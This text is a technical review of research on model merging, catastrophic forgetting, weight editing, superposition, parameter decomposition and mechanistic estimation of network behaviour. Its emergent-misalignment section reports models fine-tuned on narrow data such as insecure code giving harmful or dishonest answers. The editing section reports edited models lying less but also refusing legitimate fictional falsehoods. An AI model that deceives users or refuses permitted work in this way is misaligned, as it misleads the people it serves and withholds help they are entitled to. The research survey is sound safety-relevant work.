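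Averaging the weights of two nonlinear networks can also fail because their neurons are in a different order. Take a network that computes v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x). With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), its output is x. Swapping the two neurons gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, which is not the case here. Fine-tuning from shared starting weights makes this failure less likely, because the neurons tend to stay in the same order.

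*Model Merging* (2026) explains why short fine-tuning can be enough. Suppose two models start from the same weights and each takes one gradient step on all its data, with learning rate η. Their task vectors are −ηg_A and −ηg_B, where g is the gradient for each task, and the sum is exactly the step that joint training on both tasks would take. After that, each model computes its gradient at its own weights. After two steps, the merged weights differ from the jointly trained ones by about

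−η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

where H is the Hessian for each task. These terms describe how learning one task would have changed the gradient for the other, which separate training misses. The error grows with further training, and *Model Merging* reports that merging fully fine-tuned models gave no better results than merging models trained for a single pass over their data.

### Predicting how well two models will merge

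Some pairs of models keep nearly all their accuracy when merged, and others lose most of it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tried to predict how much accuracy a pair would keep. They fine-tuned two sizes of an image model, CLIP, on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with each of five methods. Before merging each pair, they calculated 28 measures, including the angle between the task vectors and the similarity of the models' gradients on ten examples per task. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the merged models' accuracy and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

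The correlation between the predicted score and the actual result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. It averaged 0.54 for one image model and 0.65 for the other, so the score explained roughly 30% and 42% of the variation in the results. The score is useful for ranking pairs but not for predicting their accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the weighted sum to predict accuracy itself, the correlation on new pairs fell to about 0.15.

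The distance between the two models' gradients was the most useful measure, and pairs with similar gradients merged better. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for one image model and 0.13 for the other. Leaving out the lengths, distances and angles of the task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01, but other measures based on the weight changes remained. One of these was the overlap between the main input directions that the two task vectors affect, and pairs with more overlap also merged better.

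Earlier work had proposed that some models merge well with any partner. Zhou and colleagues disagree, because the most useful measures varied with the merging method. They differed even between task arithmetic and plain averaging, which use the same formula with different values of λ. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. The earlier work studied only merges of LoRA updates, and the newer evidence comes only from image classifiers, so the question remains open for language models.

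### Forgetting and the change in outputs

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can destroy its old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

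Researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning (RL) and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of training settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved more of the old skills. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old skills.

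To find out what determines forgetting, they used a network small enough to retrain many times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, with any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone, measured how much it forgot about clothing, and fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for.

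| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the new outputs from the original ones, on the new task | 0.96 |
| The same divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Length of the weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in the hidden signals | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

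Computing the best predictor requires inputs from the new task but no data from the old ones. It also requires running the fine-tuned model, so it is useful for monitoring training but cannot be used to forecast the result beforehand. R² was lower for the language models, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues report the comparison with weight measures only for the small network.

The poor result for the Fisher-weighted length is surprising. This measure is close to the quadratic formula for the loss, with the curvature taken from the old task, so it should work well for small changes. Either the fine-tuning went beyond the range where the formula is accurate, or the calculation left out too much of the curvature.

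Earlier work had found that RL changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to 16-bit storage, which rounds away very small updates. When they stored the weights in 32 bits, the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed just as well.

### Why learning from its own answers changes a model less

Suppose the original network is given an even digit and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.6 to odd digits. In the ideal case, RL strengthens both correct answers in proportion, raising "2" to 0.75 and "4" to 0.25. SFT with the label "4" raises "4" to 1. Both networks are then always correct, but the divergence D(new‖old) is ln 2.5 = 0.92 for RL and ln 10 = 2.30 for SFT.

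Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL reaches the fully correct solution with the smallest D(new‖old). But D(old‖new) was the best predictor of forgetting, so the theorem leaves the explanation incomplete. Their experiments support the explanation more strongly. SFT on labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original outputs caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did as well as RL. The answers a model learns from therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

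*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour. The best fit under SFT gives the old behaviour no weight if all the data is new, and a weight of a tenth if a tenth of the data is old. The target mixture for RL with a penalty on divergence can still include the old behaviour.

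RL does not do better in every such model. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, a single bell curve had to cover both the old behaviour and the new one. By the time it had learned the new behaviour, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL. RL did better only when the network had a separate curve for each behaviour, a setup they consider closer to a real language model.

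The source of the demonstrations also affects forgetting. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers by Qwen3-32B caused substantially broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. This fits the KL account if imitating a less similar teacher changes the model's outputs more.

### Disputes about what causes forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting attributed to SFT comes from training settings that researchers chose only to suit the new task. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. In another test, SFT on Llama-3.1-8B matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

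*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives similar evidence from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news stories. The learning rate that worked best for the new task raised the score on questions about the stories from 15.5% to 40.9%, but lowered the mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. A lower rate raised the score on the stories to 36.3% and lowered the mathematics score only to 45.2%. Across the models tested, the largest losses were in mathematics, coding and following instructions, which are mostly skills gained after pretraining.

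These results weaken the claim that SFT itself causes forgetting, but they don't refute the link between forgetting and KL divergence, since gentler training may also keep the outputs closer to the original model's. Joshi and colleagues reran experiments from Chen and colleagues and from a later paper by Shenfeld's group. They didn't rerun those in *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the best trade-offs over many settings.

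Other experiments test the link between KL divergence and forgetting more directly. In the news-story study, the two correlated moderately on one dataset and often negatively on another, but there were only six results for each model and task. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for learning a series of tasks, gave a rank correlation of −0.65, so tasks with greater divergence tended to cause less forgetting. The correlation is negative because the method measures divergence before merging each update, then gives the most divergent updates the least weight.

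In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) propose that forgetting depends on how much of a model's internal circuit survives fine-tuning. They identified 297 attention heads in a 3-billion-weight model as its circuit for chemistry questions. About 68% of these heads were still in the circuit after RL, compared with 52% after SFT. The RL model also kept more of its old skills, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. However, the result is a poor test of the original claim, because the RL training started from the SFT model and the team measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one.

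The evidence that large weight changes cause forgetting is weaker. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that SFT overwrites what the model learned from RL because it changes the weights much more than RL does in every layer. The measured difference in the size of the changes is consistent with this explanation, but in the small digit network some small weight changes caused forgetting and some large ones did not.

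### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on tasks far from its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training language models on narrow data, such as code with security flaws, could make them behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model along a direction associated with honesty in the original model's signals. Two versions of this steering raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6% and lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%. The fine-tuned model therefore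 still responded to the original honesty direction. Since about half of the misalignment remained, a shift along that direction probably does not explain the whole effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's signals before and after narrow fine-tuning. The signals changed in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that most of what fine-tuning adds to the signals is the same for every input. If training pushes the signals in much the same direction on all prompts, narrow fine-tuning can affect answers to unrelated prompts.

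Zhang and colleagues also found that signals from the model before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. This forecasts which answers will suffer once a given dataset has been used, but a developer screening new training data also needs to know whether the dataset will cause misalignment at all. The researchers also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

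### Where to edit

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact seems to be stored does not predict which layer is best to edit. This weakens the case for targeted editing that first finds where the network stores a fact and then changes the weights there.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, choose weights by comparing signals under opposite instructions. To make a model less willing to lie on request, they ask it the same 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and then truthfully. For each input j to a layer, they measure the average signal strength under both instructions, n_j(false) and n_j(true). Up to a constant, weight W_ij gets the score

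|W_ij| · [n_j(false) − n_j(true)/r]

With r = 0.37, the score is positive only if the signal is at least 2.7 times as strong when the model has been told to lie. The method, which needs no gradients, selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their signs.

In five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, the edit raised the average share of honest answers under instructions to lie from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. The weights selected for editing differed considerably with the format of the prompts, with only 18–65% overlap among those with positive scores. But the edits did about equally well on single questions, and this overlap was only weakly related to how well an edit carried over to other formats. This is further evidence that there is no single correct place to edit a behaviour.

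### A bound that does not guarantee behaviour

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support their rule with a bound on how much deleting the selected weights can change a layer's output. If the layer's inputs stay fixed, its i-th output changes by at most the sum of |W_ij| · n_j over the deleted weights. When all the selected weights have positive scores, the bound for truthful prompts is less than 0.37 times the bound for lying prompts. They write that the argument "does not establish a guarantee about the edited model's behavior".

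One reason is that edits to earlier layers change the inputs that the bound treats as fixed. Another is that the argument compares upper limits, and the actual changes can be in the opposite order. Suppose two selected weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and their inputs are (3, 3) on a lying prompt and (1, −1) on a truthful one. The upper limits on the change from deleting both weights are then 3 and 1, respectively. But deleting them changes nothing on the lying prompt, because their contributions cancel, and changes the output by 1 on the truthful prompt.

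The edits also had side effects. In four of the five models, compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as in fiction, fell by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the facts. In multi-turn conversations, the edit raised honesty from 21.4% to 90.3% in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 58.4% to 51.3% in Falcon3-3B. A separate edit to counter instructions to be sexist reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% on average, but increased perplexity by 4% to 14% and lowered general-knowledge scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

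Control experiments show that the number of weights changed is a poor guide to an edit's effect. On average over five models, an edit based on instructions to lie reduced lying by 13.5 points, and one based on requests for fiction reduced it by 22.2. Deleting randomly chosen weights of matching size changed the rate by 0.3 points. An edit based on two truthful versions of the same request changed it by 0.1 points, although it contained 91% of the weights in the lying edit. Most of the selected weights are close to zero and have hardly any effect, so a small remainder causes nearly all of the effect.

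In these experiments, the direction of a weight change and its effect on the outputs usually predict the result better than its size does. The clearest direct comparison comes from the small digit network. For language models, the link between output change and forgetting varies considerably between studies. The better predictors require examples as well as weights, to compute gradients, record signals or compare outputs.

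## Dividing a network's weights into understandable parts

The editing method in the previous section selects individual weights, but a list of weights explains little by itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for larger parts. To explain a network this way, they have to name its parts, work out what each one computes, and correctly predict how removing one changes the output.

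The most obvious way to divide a network is into its neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes single neurons that respond to French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single role describes them.

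### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The leading explanation for neurons with several roles is superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the space of signals and letting the directions overlap. (Neurons can have several roles without any overlap. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features.)

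Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's signal is the sum of the directions of the features present. Taking the dot product of the signal with a feature's direction, then applying ReLU, reads that feature back.

| Features present | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
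| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two values of −0.5 in the top row are interference, and ReLU removes them. When two features are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, the signal is zero, just as it is when none are. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one.

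In wider layers, the directions can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. With 100 other features present, most of their interference in one readout cancels, leaving about 0.16. The number of directions that can fit with a given small overlap grows exponentially with the width.

### What a layer can compute in superposition

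A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. A standard test task is to find out, for every pair of m yes-or-no features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that can check whether two features are both present, for many pairs of features, using far fewer neurons than features. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of its features are present. The average output of the neurons that receive both A and B indicates whether both are present. Suppose each neuron receives a tenth of all features. If only A and B are present, the average is 1. If only A and C are present, just the tenth of these neurons that also receive C respond, and the average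 is 0.1.

The paper's abstract gives the width as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while Shi and colleagues give it as about √m. For a million features, that would be 10,000 or 1,000 neurons. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous. For inputs that are not in superposition, the width is proportional to (log₂ m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the width grows with the number of features, not how wide a layer must be in practice. Hänni and colleagues also alternate such layers with error-correcting layers, so that a deep network of width d can imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Shi and colleagues call the argument for this a proof sketch.

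A counting argument limits how many features a network can compute with a given number of weights. Suppose the weights determine the order in which the network outputs m features, and every order must be possible. There are m! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is about 18 million bits, or 4.6 million weights at 4 bits each, which would fill a matrix of width 2,150. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of such tasks, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as m log m and the number of neurons at least as fast as √(m log m). So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although representing m features without computing them can take as few as log m neurons.

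This limit applies to a network design that must handle any task in a large family, depending on its weights. The layer for pairs has far more outputs than the square of its number of neurons, but it doesn't break the limit, because checking all pairs is one fixed task that the weights do not have to select from a family.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links Adler and Shavit's higher capacity (close to n², compared with d^1.5) to thresholding, which turns approximate values back into exact zeros and ones after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exactness alone cannot explain the difference, because thresholding at ½ also makes the approximate answers exact. They think the results concern different tasks and rely on different ways of counting resources.

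None of these proofs shows that training finds such weights. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU to 100 separate features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that features shared neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat's team showed in 2026 that the task included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without mixing. With squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, features did share neurons, and the network used five to seven neurons for each feature. One error of 1 counts as much as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power, so the fourth power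 favours spreading the error over all features. Networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the loss.

### Explaining the signals

Most work on superposition tries to recover features from a network's signals, or activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each signal as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder approximates a feed-forward step, again with only a few units active at a time, and an attribution graph shows how strongly the active units influence one another on a particular prompt. These methods leave a lot unexplained. When researchers replaced the signals at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million units, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Attribution graphs include "error nodes" for what the transcoders miss, and they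 treat the attention pattern as given. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the behaviour.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder replaces part of the network with a different function, which may reach similar outputs through a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The sum of any subset of these components is also a possible setting of the same network's weights.

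Take a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged. Here are two ways to split its matrix into components of rank one:

Split A: [1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

Split B: [1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Suppose the inputs are always (5, 0) or (0, 5). In split A, only one component is needed for each input, and removing the other doesn't change the output. In split B, the components turn (5, 0) into (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −2.5), so both are needed for every input. Split A is better because fewer components account for each output.

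A good decomposition must give the right output whichever of the unneeded components one removes, not just when one removes them all. Suppose the input (3, 4) also occurs, for which split A needs both components. One could add a component C = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64], which passes (3, 4) through unchanged, and another component −C to keep the total the same. C alone would then give the right output for (3, 4). Repeating this for every input would produce a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. But if one removes only −C, the remaining components turn (3, 4) into (6, 8), so this decomposition fails the test.

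Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, have low rank, and reproduce the network's output with only a few active on each input. APD chooses the active components by estimating how much each one contributes to the output and keeping the top k.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that APD largely separated the individual mechanisms in three toy networks. But APD needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, perhaps because of the top-k rule. Two of the networks were of the "compressed computation" type described above, with more features than neurons. The later dispute about what such networks compute makes the results on those two less convincing.

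Each APD component is also as large as the whole network, so the method is very expensive. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the cost in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Their method, SPD, splits each matrix separately into components of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + ··· + u_C v_Cᵀ

For a 768 by 768 matrix, each component takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A second network estimates the importance g of every component on every input, from 0 to 1. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) then multiplies each component by a random number between its g and 1, and training penalises any change in the output. A component with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training also pushes the importances down, so a component keeps a high g only if weakening it would change the output.

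Goodfire, which released SPD, reports that the method finds the known mechanisms in toy networks much more reliably than earlier methods. Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2-small.

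### A complete language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the test harder in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Besides choosing strengths at random, they search for the permitted strengths that change the output most, and train the components to keep the change small in both cases. They also penalize components that are used on many inputs, because a single rank-one component can otherwise combine two unrelated jobs.

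They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Shi and colleagues put the largest published demonstrations of parameter decomposition at roughly 100 million weights, so this model is near the current limit. The decomposition covers the model's 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not its token tables. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

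| Components kept | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the components with importance above zero raises perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9, a substantial loss of quality, although the reduced model uses only about 2% of the active components on each token.

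The search for harmful combinations revealed a more serious weakness. It changed only weights that the method had marked as partly or wholly unneeded, but the KL divergence from the original outputs reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The last two values mean that the altered model gave almost no probability to tokens the original expected. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they do not think complete robustness is desirable, because such a search can combine many tiny interference effects from parts of the network that hardly matter in normal use.

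They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward steps at once. Their components gave a lower loss than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active units. When they also trained the transcoders on the model's final output, the best transcoders did better than the components under matching test conditions. But transcoders trained on the original signals did 3 to 20 times worse on signals altered by other transcoders, and vice versa. The components gave similar results in both conditions, probably because their training had included many partial removals.

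Some components have clear roles. Attention compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens, in several heads that work in parallel. In the second layer, one query component and one key component together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing this query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the layer's other query components had little effect. A researcher who studied each head separately could easily have missed this shared mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits show how strongly the components influence one another, but not the full calculation, so nobody can compute the model's output from the circuit alone.

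### Sorting directions by curvature

Merullo and colleagues (2025) split weights in another way, by how much the loss curves along different directions, using the K-FAC approximation described earlier. Directions used for general skills should have higher average curvature than those used for memorised text, because more examples depend on them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 50 on one memorised example and zero on the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction but only 0.05 for the second. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore damage memorised text most, and they found that it harmed recitation more than reasoning. This method helps sort weights by what they are used for, but it does not explain how the network recites or reasons.

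### One decomposition among many

The main objection to all these methods is that a tidy decomposition may be only one of many that fit. In the two-number layer, split A is better than split B because the inputs lie along the axes. If the inputs pointed equally often in every direction, both splits, and any rotated version of them, would need two components for almost every input, so neither the weights nor the data would give a reason to prefer one split.

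A sparse autoencoder can account for much of the variation in its input without finding the features that produced it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial signals built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the signals but recovered only three of the directions. Another kind recovered 99.9% of them, so the choice of method can determine whether the true features are found.

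One way to test a decomposition is to repeat it from different random starting points. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.28 for whole components, compared with 0.01 before training. The separate vectors u and v scored 0.48 and 0.52. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81 for their output directions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than getting the same components each time. If so, the components are a useful description of the network but not necessarily the only correct one.

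Another test is whether the number of components in use depends on how many the researchers allow. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more units whenever more were available. When two transcoders of different sizes were compared, 57% of the smaller one's units had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For the weight components, the figure was 2.7%. However, although their number was stable, components from different runs were generally not very similar, which also keeps this figure low.

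A stronger test is to predict the effect of a change that was not used to fit the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues took a component that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon, and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then wrote "o" more often. LoRA fine-tuning for the same purpose, with 10 training examples, had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer of both. The edit shows that at least one component has a predictable effect, but the researchers chose a behaviour that seemed to depend on few components.

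Tests on networks with known mechanisms could tell us more about how well parameter decomposition works, provided the networks also contain realistic interference. Olah and colleagues found in 2025 that, in a toy network, the weights that carry out a computation can be the same size as interference weights, which arise only because features overlap, so size alone isn't enough to tell them apart. They also question whether mechanisms simply add up in the weights, as parameter decomposition assumes. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real computation from interference in a network where both are known.

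## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

An accurate explanation of a network should make it easier to calculate how well the network performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reverse-engineered small transformers, then used what they learned to prove a minimum accuracy for each one. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed accuracy.

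### Proofs built on explanations

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no feed-forward step, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They all work in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as a 47. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the transformer returns the largest.

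The most direct proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the way attention averages its inputs. Each sequence can be reduced to certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. If the model is right on those, it must also be right on the original, so only the simpler sequences need checking. The shortest proofs use the explanation of how the model works. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, one check can cover many sequences whose other numbers are well below the largest.

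| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use it, but ignore that some parts hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because each simplification discards some detail of the network. Understanding the network recovers part of this loss. The last two proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses an extra fact about the network guarantees twice as much. The guarantees also tended to be higher for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

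### Why unexplained errors pile up

An explanation nearly always leaves a remainder that looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this remainder does as much harm as possible. In these transformers, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in that product is simple and about 600 times as strong as the next. To save work, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They then had to allow for the four small errors combining in the worst way. This allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

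Random errors mostly cancel, as described earlier, but someone who knows only their sizes has to allow for them all adding up. Multiplication greatly widens the gap between the typical error and this worst case. If each of four remainders is typically about 0.1 but could be as large as 1, their product is typically about 0.0001 but could also be as large as 1.

A large language model has dozens of layers with several matrices in each, so the gap can grow at many more points. The bounds that multiply layer norms have the same weakness. Avoiding it would require explaining why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and accepting "typical-case heuristic guarantees" instead.

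### From proof to estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing these methods since 2022. They start from a presumption of independence, treating two things as unrelated unless something in the network links them. Suppose a network raises an alarm only if two conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000. From these rates alone, one can prove only that the alarm rate is between zero and one in 1,000. If nothing in the weights seems to link the conditions, the natural estimate is one in a million. The estimate could be wrong, and discovering a link would change it, but making it does not require assuming that every unexplained error takes its worst value.

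ARC uses the term *mechanistic estimate* for an estimate of a network's average behaviour that is deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from examples. The definition is informal and doesn't require the estimate to be good. If a network has to choose one of ten numbers, guessing that its accuracy is 10% counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

ARC compares its estimates with random sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The expected squared error of that average is V/N, where V is the variance of a single output, so using a hundred times as many inputs makes the typical error ten times smaller. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always achieve a squared error at least as low as sampling's with the same amount of computation. It calls this the *matching sampling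 principle*.

The advice would describe structure that training has put into the weights. The principle would be trivial if the advice could contain the answer, so in its full statement ARC requires good estimates on randomly chosen questions about the network. Whether such advice always exists depends on whether every striking regularity has an explanation, which is what the no-coincidence conjecture in the next section is about.

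In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give the intuition behind a conjecture they call bold, which is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing what to check. If the conjecture is true, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

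### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues have shown that a method called cumulant propagation can beat sampling in one setting. In the simplest case, a single neuron has weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs that each follow a standard bell curve. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. If the second weight rises to 4.4, the same calculation, which needs no sampling, gives a standard deviation of 5.33 and an average output of about 2.12.

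The estimate is a function of the weights, so it also predicts the effect of changing them. Its slope with respect to the second weight is 0.32, so raising that weight by 0.4 should add 0.128 to the average output. The full formula gives an increase of 0.130. Measuring this increase by sampling, with a typical error of a tenth of its size, would take about 100,000 random inputs for each version of the neuron, or a few hundred if both versions received the same inputs.

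After the first layer of a real network, the signals no longer follow a bell curve, and signals from different neurons are related because the neurons share inputs. Cumulants are numbers that describe both effects. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a signal is, and how three signals vary together beyond what their pairwise relationships explain. For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

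Wu and colleagues choose a highest order K to keep track of, then work through the network:

1. They start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
2. At each matrix multiplication, they transform the cumulants they have. Means μ become Wμ, covariances C become WCWᵀ, and third-order cumulants are multiplied by three copies of W.
3. At each ReLU, they replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well over the bell curve for that neuron. This gives approximate cumulants for the outputs.
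4. At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs.

The ReLU step becomes more accurate as layers get wider. If two neurons' sums follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + terms in c⁴ and higher powers

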